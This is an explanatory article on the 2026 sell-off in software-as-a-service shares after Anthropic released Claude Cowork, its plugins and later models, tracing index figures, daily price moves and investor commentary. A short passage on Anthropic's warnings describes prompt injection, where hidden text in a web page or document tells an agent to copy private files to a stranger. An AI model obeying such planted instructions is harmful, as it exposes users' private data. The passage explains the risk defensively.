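# The 2026 fall in software shares after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork

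## What did Anthropic release, and what do software companies sell?

On 12 January 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. That week, shares fell in companies that sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription. The shares fell much further after 30 January, when Anthropic added plugins that each adapt Cowork to one kind of work, such as legal review. Share prices reached a low in April and had recovered by October. A trader at the investment bank Jefferies nicknamed the episode the "SaaSpocalypse".

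### How a SaaS company earns money

A SaaS customer pays for access to software it never owns, often for a year or more at a time. The bill commonly depends on the number of seats, each of which is a licence for one user. Anthropic sells some of its own products this way. In late 2026, its *Claude Cowork* product page listed a team plan at 20 dollars per seat per month, so an office of 50 people would pay 1,000 dollars a month and an office of 40 would pay 800.

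The accounts of Salesforce, which sells software for tracking customers and sales, show how this affects a business. In its annual report for the year to 31 January 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported revenue of 41.5 billion dollars, about 95% of it from subscriptions and support. The company generally invoices customers a year in advance and asks for payment within 30 days, so it tends to receive the cash before it provides the service. Customers had also signed contracts for 72.4 billion dollars that Salesforce had yet to count as revenue. Of that, 35.1 billion was due within 12 months, equal to about 85% of the revenue for the year just ended.

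Revenue then depends on renewals. Salesforce loses about 8% of the yearly value of its contracts each year, counting both customers who leave and those who cut back. At that rate, with no new sales, 100 dollars of yearly subscriptions would still bring in about 66 dollars a year after five years. ServiceNow, whose software handles requests and routine processes inside large organisations, reported a renewal rate of 98% for the last quarter of 2025. *Why SaaS Stocks Have Dropped*, by the consultancy Bain, puts the industry average lower, at around 90% or better, excluding extra sales to existing customers.

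Serving one more subscriber also costs little once the software exists. For 2025, ServiceNow (2026) reported 12.9 billion dollars of subscription revenue out of a total of 13.3 billion, and it kept about 80 cents of each subscription dollar after the direct costs of providing the service. (Selling the software and developing the next version come out of those 80 cents, and they are expensive.)

Investors liked this combination for years. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Disruption Fear Sparks Investor Scrutiny of Software Stocks* (2025) cites high profit margins, low capital requirements and years of room to grow as the reasons. Someone who buys such a share at a high price is paying for profits many years away, which is reasonable if nearly every customer renews. But if the share of revenue Salesforce loses each year doubled to 16%, the 100 dollars would shrink to about 42 after five years instead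 of 66. Because customers sign long contracts, little of that damage would appear in the first year's revenue, so investors who fear it have to act on a guess.

### The companies that recur

Intuit makes TurboTax, which Americans use to prepare tax returns, and QuickBooks, which small businesses use for accounting. Adobe makes Photoshop and other programs for design and documents. Salesforce's main product holds a company's customer records. The industry calls this kind of software a system of record, meaning that it holds a company's authoritative data. ServiceNow's software is best known for its use in IT departments. When an employee reports a broken laptop, for example, the software sends the request to whoever must approve or make the repair.

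Thomson Reuters differs from the others because its customers pay for content as much as for software. Its main legal product is Westlaw, a research database for lawyers, and it also sells them an AI assistant called CoCounsel. It earns money in much the same way as the others, and classes 98% of the revenue from its legal business as recurring.

Several of these shares were falling before Cowork existed. In August 2025, Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow were among the year's worst performers in the S&P 500, the index of 500 large US companies, according to Advisor Perspectives. Each had lost at least 16%, and the losses were already being attributed to fear of AI.

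### What Cowork did

An AI agent uses files and tools to carry out tasks with several steps, instead of only answering questions. Cowork launched as a new tab in the desktop app for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), the user gives Claude access to a folder on the computer, and Claude can then read, edit or create files there.

One of Anthropic's examples was an expense sheet made from screenshots. Suppose a folder holds forty pictures of receipts. The user picks the folder and types a request for a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan, opens the pictures, finds the date, seller and amount on each, and saves them as rows in a new spreadsheet in the same folder. With an ordinary chatbot, the user would have to upload the pictures and move the answer into a spreadsheet.

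Anthropic's tutorial *Cowork, a research preview* describes how the product works. Claude asks permission before it writes to a folder. A sidebar lists the steps and the files in use, so the user can intervene partway through or leave and come back to the result. For a large job, Claude can start sub-agents that work on separate parts at the same time, each with a fresh memory. It then combines their findings. Connectors link Claude to outside services such as email or a calendar, and a browser extension lets it read web pages and fill in forms.

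The programmer Willison (2026) published a test of Cowork on launch day in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*. Willison pointed Cowork at a folder of draft blog posts and asked which recent ones were unpublished and closest to ready. Claude ran a command to list the files changed in the last 90 days and found 46. It then searched Willison's website 44 times to see which drafts had already appeared there, and recommended three. Willison called the response good apart from one mistake, which only someone who knew the third draft's history could have caught. That draft was a set of upgrade instructions that had already come out elsewhere and was never meant for the blog.

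### Where it came from

Cowork is closely related to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which most of them ran by typing commands into a terminal. Programmers soon began using it for tasks other than programming. VentureBeat quoted a post in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, listed some of these uses: researching holidays, making slide decks, clearing out email, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, and controlling an oven. In response, Anthropic made Cowork, a version for people who had never opened a terminal.

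The team built Cowork in about a week and a half. VentureBeat attributes that figure to Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic employee who gave it on a livestream, while *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) attributes it to Cherny and adds that the team largely used Claude Code to do the work. The speed impressed people and made uncomfortable news for anyone holding software shares, but it is somewhat less impressive because the hard part already existed. Willison judged Cowork to be regular Claude Code in a less intimidating interface, with one real addition, a virtual machine. This is a simulated computer inside the user's own, where Claude works with only the files the user has shared.

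So programmers with Claude Code could already do almost everything that Cowork offered. The launch extended that ability to a much larger group of people, or at least promised to.

### Who could use it

Hardly anyone could use Cowork in its first days. Anthropic released it as a "research preview", its label for an early release, only on macOS and only for subscribers to the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got access on Friday 16 January, the last trading day of the launch week. The Team and Enterprise plans, which companies buy, followed on 23 January, and a Windows version on 10 February. Early sessions stayed on one machine and could not use Claude's memory feature. No large company could have replaced a SaaS product with Cowork in the week when the shares first fell, so investors who sold because of it were betting on later versions.

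Early coverage didn't treat the big software companies as the obvious victims either. In *Fortune* the day after the launch, Nolan named Microsoft's Copilot as a competitor and reported that founders of AI start-ups were worried. Dozens of these start-ups had raised money to do what Cowork now did with files and documents.

### Anthropic's warnings

In its launch post, Anthropic warned of two dangers. The first was that Claude could delete files if told to, and since it might misread an instruction, Anthropic advised users to be very clear about such actions. The second was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an attacker might add a line to a web page or a downloaded document, invisible to human readers, telling the agent to copy private files to a stranger. Anthropic had built defences but wrote that agent safety was "still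 an active area of development in the industry".

On its help page, which Willison quoted, Anthropic told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files "like financial documents" and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an attack. Willison thought it unfair to ask people who are not programmers to watch for such actions, and it is hard to see how an office worker would do so. The advice about financial documents fits poorly with the expense sheet. Much of what Intuit's customers do with its software also involves the kind of file that Anthropic was telling people to keep away from Cowork.

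### Three ways to measure the fall

Press reports of the fall give many different percentages. Most come from one of three measures, or from something with a confusingly similar name.

The Morgan Stanley basket, a group of SaaS shares that the bank tracks, is the narrowest of the three and the source of January's most quoted figure. Slashdot's *'No Reasons To Own'* (2026), which carries the text of a Bloomberg report, says the basket had fallen 15% so far that year, after falling 11% in 2025. The two falls combine to about 24%. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) repeated the 15% as a figure for SaaS shares in general, without mentioning the basket, and its headline attributed the fall to Cowork. But the 15% is measured from 1 January, so it includes trading from before Cowork came out.

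The software index is the Standard and Poor's (S&P) 500 software and services index, which covers only large US companies and includes IT services firms as well as software makers. Like all S&P 500 sector indexes, it weights each company by market value (Wang, 2026, *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices*), so Microsoft has a large influence on it. Microsoft made up nearly half of a US software and services index from another index company, MSCI, that uses the same industry classification (MSCI, 2025).

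The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV) is an exchange-traded fund that, according to iShares, follows an index of North American software companies and some interactive media and services firms. Microsoft makes up a far smaller part of the fund, according to the holdings listed in Stock Analysis' *iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV)*.

| Company | Weight in MSCI's index, April 2025 | Weight in IGV, March 2026 |
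|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 47.6% | 9.2% |
| Salesforce | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Intuit | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Adobe | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| ServiceNow | 3.4% | 3.8% |

If Salesforce, Intuit, Adobe and ServiceNow all fell by 10% on a day when no other share moved, then with these weights IGV would lose about 2% and the MSCI index about 1.4%, while a basket of only those four would lose 10%. If Microsoft alone fell by 10%, the MSCI index would lose almost 5%, IGV would lose less than 1%, and a SaaS basket without Microsoft would not move.

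WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) reported in February that the S&P Software & Services Select Industry Index was down 21% for the year. Despite the similar name, this is not the same as the software index. It draws on the whole US market and, like the other Select Industry indexes Wang describes, starts from equal weights, so a small software company can count for about as much as Microsoft.

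The choice of dates matters just as much. *Claude Cowork Plugins Trigger a SaaS Stock Selloff*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that what it calls the S&P Software & Services Index fell 25% from 12 January to 23 February. Bain also reports a 25% fall, but measures it from the highest point of the previous 12 months and uses "broad software indices" that it does not name. Bain also reports that those indexes fell 15% over "the past few weeks", which is unrelated to the 15% figure for the Morgan Stanley basket.

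## What happened to software shares in the week of the launch?

Cowork came out on a Monday. Software shares rose slightly that day, then fell on each of the next four. By the close on Friday 16 January, Intuit had lost 16%, its worst week since 2022, and Adobe and Salesforce had each lost more than 11%. Those figures come from a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026). IGV, which holds a much wider range of software companies, lost 6.4%.

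The rest of the market barely moved. Over the same five days, the S&P 500 lost 0.4% and the Nasdaq composite, which includes many technology companies, lost 0.7%, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 1/16/2026* (2026). An index of smaller US companies gained 2%. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was close to its record high.

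### Monday to Friday

The prices in Options Analysis Suite's *IGV Options History* (2026) show when the selling happened.

| Date | IGV price, dollars | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 9 January | 105.05 | +0.5% |
| Monday 12 January (launch) | 105.38 | +0.3% |
| Tuesday 13 January | 103.20 | −2.1% |
| Wednesday 14 January | 100.84 | −2.3% |
| Thursday 15 January | 99.84 | −1.0% |
| Friday 16 January | 98.37 | −1.5% |

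Software shares fell much more than the wider market on Tuesday. The S&P 500 slipped only 0.2% from the record it had set on Monday, and the Nasdaq composite only 0.1%, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street pulls back from its records* (2026). But Salesforce, Workday (which sells software for managing staff) and Atlassian (whose products help teams track projects) each fell by at least 4%. Dow Jones' *Worries Deepen for Software Stocks* (2026), an article from the middle of Wednesday's trading, named Cowork as the immediate catalyst. The timing fits, since Tuesday was the first trading day after the launch.

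Options traders also reacted on Tuesday. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the price falls, and nervous shareholders buy puts as insurance. About 1,200 puts on IGV traded on Monday, 19,000 on Tuesday and 22,000 on Wednesday. Monday was unusually quiet, as more than 7,000 puts had traded on each of the previous two trading days. Every put has a buyer and a seller, so the increase shows only that many more people were trading on the chance of a fall.

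Wednesday's fall is harder to separate from other market news. Stocktwits' *Intuit Stock Falls Off A Cliff Amid Market Pressure* (2026) attributes a wider sell-off that day to disappointing results from the banks Wells Fargo and Citigroup. The Nasdaq composite lost 1.1%, and IGV lost about twice as much. Intuit fell 6.4%, its worst day since August 2024, and nearly three times the usual number of its shares changed hands.

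It was also Intuit's fourth fall in a row. The run therefore began on Friday 9 January, before Cowork was public. The four falls came to about 13.2%, and if Wednesday's is taken out, the other three come to about 7%. (The 16% for the week counts from Friday's close, so it leaves out that first fall.)

The selling slowed on Thursday and picked up again on Friday, the day Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its $20 plan. Intuit traded at $542, its lowest price since April 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Intuit Stock Price Hits 40-week Low* (2026).

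In *How Claude Code “is the ChatGPT moment repeated”*, Kawa measured how unusual this was using data going back to 2001. When IGV had fallen at least 5% over a month, a fund that follows the S&P 500 had typically fallen 5% to 6% as well. In less than 3% of cases, that fund had risen by 1% or more. This happened 28 times in 25 years, including on each of the latest three trading days. Those three cases amount to one rare event, since each looks back over nearly the same month.

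Intuit, Adobe and Salesforce, the three companies in the headlines, account for only about a third of IGV's 6.4% loss. Going by the fund's weights in March, they made up roughly 17% of it, so their falls would have lowered it by about 2 percentage points. The other 83% must have fallen by about 5% on average. ServiceNow, for example, was trading at its lowest price in years.

### Where the 15% came from

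On Sunday 18 January, Semafor reported a 15% fall. The figure came from the Bloomberg report, which gave it as the Morgan Stanley basket's loss since New Year, not since the launch.

Semafor also dropped a caveat when it condensed Bloomberg's report. It quoted Bloomberg as writing that Cowork was "just the type of capabilities" that software investors had been fearing. In Bloomberg's text, which Slashdot reproduced in part, the sentence begins "While unproven" and attributes the judgement to Jordan Klein, a technology specialist at Mizuho Securities.

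Nearly all of IGV's fall between New Year and 16 January came in the launch week. A second article by Stocktwits (2026) put the fund's loss at 6.4% for that week and 7% for the month so far. If the fund was worth 100 at the end of December, it was worth 93 after the 7% loss, and so it began the launch week at 93 divided by 0.936, or about 99.4. It had therefore lost only about 0.6% in the six trading days before the launch week.

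The same figures imply that IGV fell by about 3% on 2 January, the first trading day of the year. It then rose until 7 January and fell slightly before the weekend.

Nobody appears to have published the same split for the Morgan Stanley basket. *Tech's riding the AI boom* (Burns, 2026) charts the basket against the Nasdaq 100 but gives no figure for the week. IGV is a poor substitute because Microsoft, Palantir, Oracle and AppLovin have large weights in it, and none of them is a typical seller of office subscriptions. The two had already diverged in 2025, when the basket lost 11% and IGV returned 5.6%, according to iShares.

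If the basket had lost only 0.6% before the launch week, as IGV did, it would have had to fall about 14.5% during the week to reach a 15% loss. The average company in the basket would have done nearly as badly as Intuit, whose fall led the news. If the average company instead fell 11%, roughly as Adobe and Salesforce did, the basket was already down about 4.5% when the week began.

The second case looks more likely. Stocktwits described investors moving money from specialised software companies into chipmakers from the start of the year, with Cowork speeding up the sell-off. Sherwood News' *Claude Cowork the newest fuel for an AI-driven de-rating of software stocks* (2026) reported that software had begun 2026 by trailing chip shares by a record margin. If the second case is right, the basket lost about 11% in launch week. This estimate is based on a handful of shares, and Morgan Stanley's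 daily figures could easily change it by a couple of percentage points.

The January fall followed an 11% loss in 2025, a year when other technology shares did well. Many owners of software shares had hoped 2026 would be better, but the basket had its worst start to a year since 2022.

### What investors said

Klein's comments come from a note to clients dated Wednesday 14 January, and software shares fell for two more days after that. Klein wrote that many "buysiders", the people who choose investments for funds, saw "no reasons to own software no matter how cheap or beaten down" the shares became. "They assume zero catalysts for a re-rate exist right now," Klein added, meaning that they saw nothing at the time that would make investors willing to pay more for the same earnings.

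Klein was reporting the mood of other investors, which helps to explain why low prices weren't attracting buyers. The Morgan Stanley basket was already cheaper relative to analysts' earnings forecasts than at any time on record. But an investor who thinks a share is cheap still needs a reason to expect that others will come to agree, and according to Klein these investors couldn't see one.

Bryan Wong, a portfolio manager at Osterweis Capital Management, told Bloomberg that the news from Anthropic "underlines how difficult it is to assess what growth can look like". The pace of change and the level of uncertainty were both about as high as Wong could remember, and Wong found it hard to value companies that might have to compete with AI agents working around the clock and finishing big projects in a day.

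Wong's complaint was that nobody could forecast Salesforce's or Adobe's revenue with much confidence, not that it would shrink. That is a serious problem for shares priced on profits expected far in the future. Jonathan Cofsky, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson Investors, said there was "a lot less certainty" about what AI would do to software than about chipmakers' sales. Nvidia's sales were easier to predict because its biggest customers, including Microsoft and Amazon, had committed to heavy spending on AI equipment.

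Some of the selling had more to do with exhaustion. Brent Thill, who follows software companies at Jefferies, said clients were saying "I can't take the pain anymore".

Others had reached gloomy conclusions before Cowork existed. Jordi Visser of 22V Research wrote in a note of 7 January that capable AI agents were "no longer a 2027 or 2028 story" and had already arrived. He argued that companies would have much less reason to buy a sophisticated system if an expert in some field could build one in hours. By the end of launch week, an essay by Doug O'Laughlin, president of the research firm SemiAnalysis, was also circulating. In it he compared Claude Code, the programmers' tool on which Anthropic had based Cowork, with the arrival of ChatGPT, and predicted that Claude Code's successors would hurt a large part of the software industry. For investors who had been following Claude Code, Cowork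 confirmed what they already believed.

Cowork had this effect even though it was a research preview, with launch demonstrations that the Dow Jones article called "rudimentary". The article also described how Salesforce started. In the 1990s Siebel Systems was the leading seller of software for managing customer relations, and its clients ran the software on their own machines after an installation that could take more than a year. Salesforce offered a simpler product through a web browser, at first to small and medium-sized firms. Siebel dismissed it as a toy, but eventually lost its large customers to Salesforce. Anyone who remembered this would have been slow to dismiss Cowork for being crude, though the precedent is only suggestive because many crude products never improve.

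Amateur investors were much more optimistic. On Stocktwits, a social network for discussing shares, the measure of users' sentiment about Intuit stood at 93 out of 100 late on Wednesday, which the site classes as "extremely bullish". One user thought the fall "smells like a tasty opportunity". Several banks also expected the sector to recover during 2026. But Intuit's shares fell further, from about 566 dollars at Wednesday's close to 531 at one point on Tuesday 20 January, their lowest since November 2023.

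### The rest of January

IGV fell for two more trading days after the launch week, to 95.23 dollars on 21 January. It then recovered briefly, reaching 99.06 dollars on 26 January, slightly above its price at the end of launch week.

IGV fell 5.4% on Thursday 29 January, the day before Anthropic released its plugins. That was more than its combined fall on any two days of the launch week. On Friday it lost another 1.9% and ended the month at 90.05 dollars, down about 15% since New Year. Bloomberg had reported the same percentage fall for the Morgan Stanley basket two weeks earlier.

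## Why did the fall become much larger in February?

IGV lost 12% over the first four trading days of February, almost twice its loss in the launch week. News reports mostly blamed the 11 plugins that Anthropic released for Cowork on Friday 30 January, especially one for lawyers. Software investors were already nervous. On Thursday 29 January, Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value, about a tenth of its total, after reporting slower growth in cloud computing, according to Bloomberg (2026).

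### The 11 plugins

A plugin packages things that a user would otherwise have to explain to Claude repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, a plugin can include skills, slash commands, and the connectors and sub-agents that Cowork already used. Skills are written instructions for a kind of task, which Claude uses when they are relevant. Slash commands start a particular task when the user types a slash and a name.

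Eight of the 11 plugins each covered one field of work: sales, marketing, customer support, finance, law, data analysis, product management and biology research. The other three helped people manage tasks and calendars, search across a company's files, and write their own plugins. A salesperson could connect the sales plugin to the company's customer records and describe how the company sells. Claude could then research a possible customer or write the follow-up after a call.

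Anthropic made all 11 plugins open source, so anyone could download, read and change them. Anthropic's *Knowledge Work Plugins* describes every part as a text file, written in markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) or JSON (a format for settings), so the plugins contained no program code in the usual sense. Anyone who paid for Claude could use them, though only as a research preview. Each plugin was stored on a single user's computer, and tools for sharing them across a company did not arrive until weeks later.

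The launch announcement was four paragraphs long, according to *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026). Anthropic had presented the plugins as a fairly minor update, according to *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026). In Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026), however, Scott White, who runs Anthropic's products for businesses, called the release a transition from a helpful assistant to "a full collaborator" and said that customers could hand over entire projects.

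### What the legal plugin did

The legal plugin is for in-house lawyers, who work for a company instead of a law firm. Anthropic's guide to it, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, explains how the plugin reviews a contract. The legal team first writes a playbook, a text file that sets out the terms the company wants, the terms it will accept, and those that a senior lawyer must see. The standard position in the sample playbook is to cap liability, the amount one side can owe the other if something goes wrong, at 12 months of fees. A cap of 6 to 24 months is acceptable, and a contract with no cap goes to a senior lawyer.

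Suppose a supplier charges 10,000 dollars a month and sends a contract that caps liability at 180,000 dollars. The lawyer types the review command, uploads the contract and tells Claude which side the company is on. Claude compares each clause with the playbook. The cap equals 18 months of fees, which differs from the standard position but is within the acceptable range. Claude marks every clause green, yellow or red, and suggests new wording for the yellow and red ones.

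The plugin also sorts non-disclosure agreements into green ones that can be sent for signature, yellow ones with specific points for a lawyer to check, and red ones that need a full review. It includes instructions for complying with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and for responding when people ask what data a company has about them. Other commands look up existing agreements with a supplier, write briefings and draft standard replies. Anthropic says in the guide that the plugin does not give legal advice and that licensed lawyers should review its output.

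Harrington, writing on a law blog, said that the legal skill at the centre of the panic was roughly 250 lines of markdown, included in a 20-dollar-a-month subscription. Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, called the plugin "effectively a set of prompts" in Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. He said that law firms were already using similar prompts in other AI tools, and that the plugin's prompts would work with any language model. The new part was that Cowork could apply them to files on the lawyer's own computer.

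The plugin was a set of instructions and contained no case law, so it could not replace Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research database. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, wrote that the plugin threatened the company's newer software for routine legal work, including contract review. Thomson Reuters was counting on that software for growth and expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in 2026.

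Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora were selling AI tools to lawyers long before the plugin, and the big legal publishers had survived them. But *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* (Reinicke, Easton and Ren) pointed out that those start-ups build on models from companies like Anthropic. Now a company that made the model was selling the finished tool as well. Michael Kennedy, who heads innovation at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that the plugin contained nothing technically new and that the market paid attention because it was a polished product with Anthropic's name on it. Kennedy read the fall in legal shares as a bet against the publishers' future growth more than against their survival.

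### Friday, Monday or Tuesday?

Anthropic launched the plugins on Friday 30 January, though some accounts give the date as 2 or 3 February. Axios published its article that Friday, and Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), written the following Tuesday, also dates the launch to Friday.

The later dates probably reflect when people noticed the plugin. Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology site, first reported on it on Monday morning, according to the site's article *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026). The shares plunged on Tuesday, and several reports did not clearly separate the plunge from the release. For example, Mishra (2026) wrote in *Software 'SaaSpocalypse'* that the rout "intensified on Tuesday after" Anthropic released the tool, which is true but easy to misread as saying that the release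 was also on Tuesday.

The delay is odd, because share prices usually react to important news within minutes. IGV fell 1.9% on Friday and, judging by its total for the year, between 1% and 2% on Monday. Those are ordinary losses for a fund in a bad month. Either few investors had heard of the plugins before Tuesday, or they knew about them but saw no reason to sell until others did.

### The session of 3 February

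Selling began in London, where RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, was down 11% by 12:30 GMT, two hours before the New York market opened, according to Sharecast News (2026). The legal and business publisher Wolters Kluwer was down 8.8% in Amsterdam, and Thomson Reuters had lost 8.3% in premarket trading in New York.

Thomson Reuters fell by as much as 20.7% after the market opened, according to Wallstreetcn's *US stocks erupt in AI panic!* (2026), and closed down 15.8%. Other reports from that day give falls of nearly 11%, over 17% or nearly 18% because each reporter took the price at a different hour before the close.

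The selling then spread to companies with no legal business. None of the 11 plugins prepared tax returns, but shares in the tax-software company Intuit fell nearly 11%, according to *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (Lee and Salve, 2026). *Tech stocks go into free fall* (Edwards, 2026) lists closing prices for Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft. Goodman gives only a range, 7% to 11%, for the losses at Adobe, Salesforce and the electronic-signature company DocuSign.

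| Share or fund | Fall reported during trading | Fall at the close | Source for the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | more than 20% | 19.7% | Reuters |
| Thomson Reuters | up to 20.7% | 15.8% | Mishra |
| RELX | 11% at 12:30 GMT | 14% | Reuters |
| Wolters Kluwer | 8.8% at 12:30 GMT | about 13% | Reuters |
| Intuit | | nearly 11% | Lee and Salve |
| Adobe | | 7% to 11% | Goodman |
| ServiceNow | | 7.0% | Edwards |
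| Salesforce | | 6.9% | Edwards |
| Microsoft | more than 3% | 2.9% | Edwards |
| IGV | up to 5.6% | 4.6% | Reinicke and colleagues |

LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online to consumers and small businesses, fell the most. The financial-data company FactSet lost 10.5%. A basket of US software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks fell 6%, its largest one-day loss since April 2025, when new US tariffs pushed down the whole market. This time the S&P 500 lost only 0.84%. Most of its members rose, and Walmart's market value passed a trillion dollars.

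Jackson Ader, a software analyst at the bank KeyBanc, explained in Ford and Reinicke's article why the selling spread: "While today it's legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance." But plugins for sales, marketing and finance had already come out, on the same Friday as the legal one. Even a software analyst had described them as a future threat, which suggests that many people were selling based on headlines. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager in Toronto, told Reuters that "sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later".

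On Monday evening, investors also got news from the data-analysis company Palantir, which reported that its quarterly revenue had grown 70%. On the call with investors, its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Palantir's AI could cut some complex moves to new SAP systems from years to as little as two weeks. SAP sells the software that many large companies use to run their accounts and supply chains. Edwards attributes Tuesday's fall to Sankar's claim, and two Jefferies analysts who cover Indian technology companies named Palantir and the Cowork plugins together. Palantir's shares rose by nearly 7% on Tuesday. Nobody can divide the day's losses between the two announcements, although the legal publishers' losses must have come mostly from Anthropic's.

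### "SaaSpocalypse"

The nickname comes from Jeffrey Favuzza, on the share-trading desk at Jefferies. "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse,' an apocalypse for software-as-a-service stocks," he said in Bloomberg's *'Get Me Out'*. He described the trading as "very much 'get me out' style selling".

The Bloomberg article quoting Favuzza gives Thomson Reuters' price from before the New York opening on 3 February, so he had used the word before most of that day's selling. Many later accounts nevertheless treat the word as a reaction to that day's plunge. The article is largely about January, the worst month for North American software shares since October 2008, and "We call it" suggests that the desk had been using the name for a while.

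Favuzza had been asking clients for their "hold-your-nose level", the price at which they would buy despite their doubts, and none had a firm answer. Favuzza thought such extreme selling would produce some very attractive opportunities, but found it hard to see what would lift the companies' results in 2026 or 2027.

### 285 billion, 830 billion or a trillion dollars?

Headlines in the first week of February put the losses at anywhere from $285 billion to $1 trillion. The figures cover different groups of shares over different periods.

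| Loss in market value | Dates | Shares counted |
|---|---|---|
| 285 billion dollars | Tuesday 3 February | Software, financial services and asset management |
| 611 billion dollars | 2 to 6 February | 164 companies in the same three sectors |
| About 830 billion dollars | Six sessions to 4 February | Software index |
| About 1 trillion dollars | 28 January to 5 February | Software index |
| Almost 1 trillion dollars | Seven days to 4 February | Companies held by IGV |

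The $285 billion figure comes from Reinicke and colleagues' report for Bloomberg and covers one day of losses. It includes lenders and investment firms because many of them had lent to software companies or owned them. Goodman describes the same sum as the loss of Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal shares over five days, which cannot be right. To lose $285 billion in a 15% fall, those companies would have had to be worth $1.9 trillion beforehand, and they were worth a small fraction of that.

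The $830 billion and Singh and Ahmed's $1 trillion come from the same running count of losses in the software index. The count stood at $830 billion on Wednesday 4 February, and Singh and Ahmed reported the $1 trillion the next day, the seventh day of losses in a row. Ford and Reinicke's "almost $1 trillion" is a separate calculation for the companies in IGV. Adding it to the index losses would count Microsoft, Salesforce and many others twice.

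Both trillion-dollar totals include 29 January, when Microsoft alone lost $357 billion in market value. So more than a third of the best-known total came from the market's reaction to one company's bad results, the day before Anthropic released the plugins. Microsoft contributed much less to IGV's percentage loss, but much of that loss also came before February. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reported that IGV had fallen by more than 14% in the six sessions to 3 February. It had already fallen by 9% at the close on 30 January.

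In mid-February, Fortune (2026) reported another trillion-dollar loss, this time at the big technology companies spending most on AI, whose shareholders feared that the spending would never pay off. Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura, thought this fear contradicted the fear that AI would destroy other companies. "Those two things can't be true at the same time," she said. Both can be true if AI becomes powerful and cheap, but few of the people selling in February seem to have had such a specific forecast in mind.

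### Claude Opus 4.6

On Wednesday 4 February, most of the legal and data companies that had fallen hardest recovered a little (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). The software index kept falling, and on Thursday it lost another 4.6%, the same percentage that IGV had lost on Tuesday. ServiceNow fell 7.6% on Thursday, Microsoft 5% and Salesforce 4.7%.

Thomson Reuters published its results that same Thursday. They were largely in line with forecasts, and the company raised its dividend, but its shares fell 5.6%. Ben Snider, who advises Goldman Sachs' clients on US shares, told Singh and Ahmed that good results would often be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk". February was so much worse than January in large part because investors were worried about renewals several years away, and no company could publish a figure that would show whether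 customers would renew.

Falling prices also led to more selling. "We start with just selling off software, now we're selling everything," Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told Ford and Reinicke. He added that a large enough fall leads other people to sell. The newsletter ARPU points to hedge funds that divide their money among many small teams. Each team has strict loss limits, so it has to sell quickly when prices drop, whatever it thinks of the companies.

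Anthropic then released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Thursday. (Goodman dates it to 6 February, but Nolan's article of that day puts the release on Thursday.) The model could set up a team of agents that worked on different parts of a project at the same time and messaged each other. It could take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large stack of company reports, and build slides inside PowerPoint. Anthropic promoted it for financial research, such as finding companies that meet an investor's criteria or gathering facts before a takeover.

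FactSet, which sells data and research tools to investors, fell 10% after the release. S&P Global, Moody's and the exchange company Nasdaq also fell sharply. On Tuesday, Anthropic's legal tool had similarly hit companies that serve lawyers. This pattern makes the link to Anthropic more believable than a general fall would. The effect on software as a whole is much harder to see, because the index was already in its seventh day of losses and OpenAI released a new coding model on the same Thursday.

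Software shares then rose by 2% on Friday, according to Kitco's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026). Thomson Reuters' Canadian shares still ended the week down 20%, their steepest weekly fall ever. HubSpot, Atlassian and the security company Zscaler each lost more than 16%.

### COBOL and the Citrini scenario

The recovery was brief for many companies. By 17 February, Intuit's shares had fallen 40% since New Year and Workday's 33%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), and fund managers said it was still too early to buy. Traders had begun to talk about an "AI scare trade", in which they sold shares in any company that AI might plausibly harm.

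IBM's shares fell 13% on Monday 23 February, when Anthropic announced that Claude Code could help modernise software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Many banks, insurers and government agencies still depend on COBOL programs, which often run on IBM's mainframe computers. IBM sells these computers and is also paid to update the software on them. Replacing a COBOL program is slow because the people who wrote it have usually retired, so someone must first work out what it does and which other programs rely on it. Anthropic argued that Claude Code could do much of this investigation.

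As with the legal plugin, the announcement described a use for AI that customers could already have tried, because Claude Code had been reading and explaining old programs for months.

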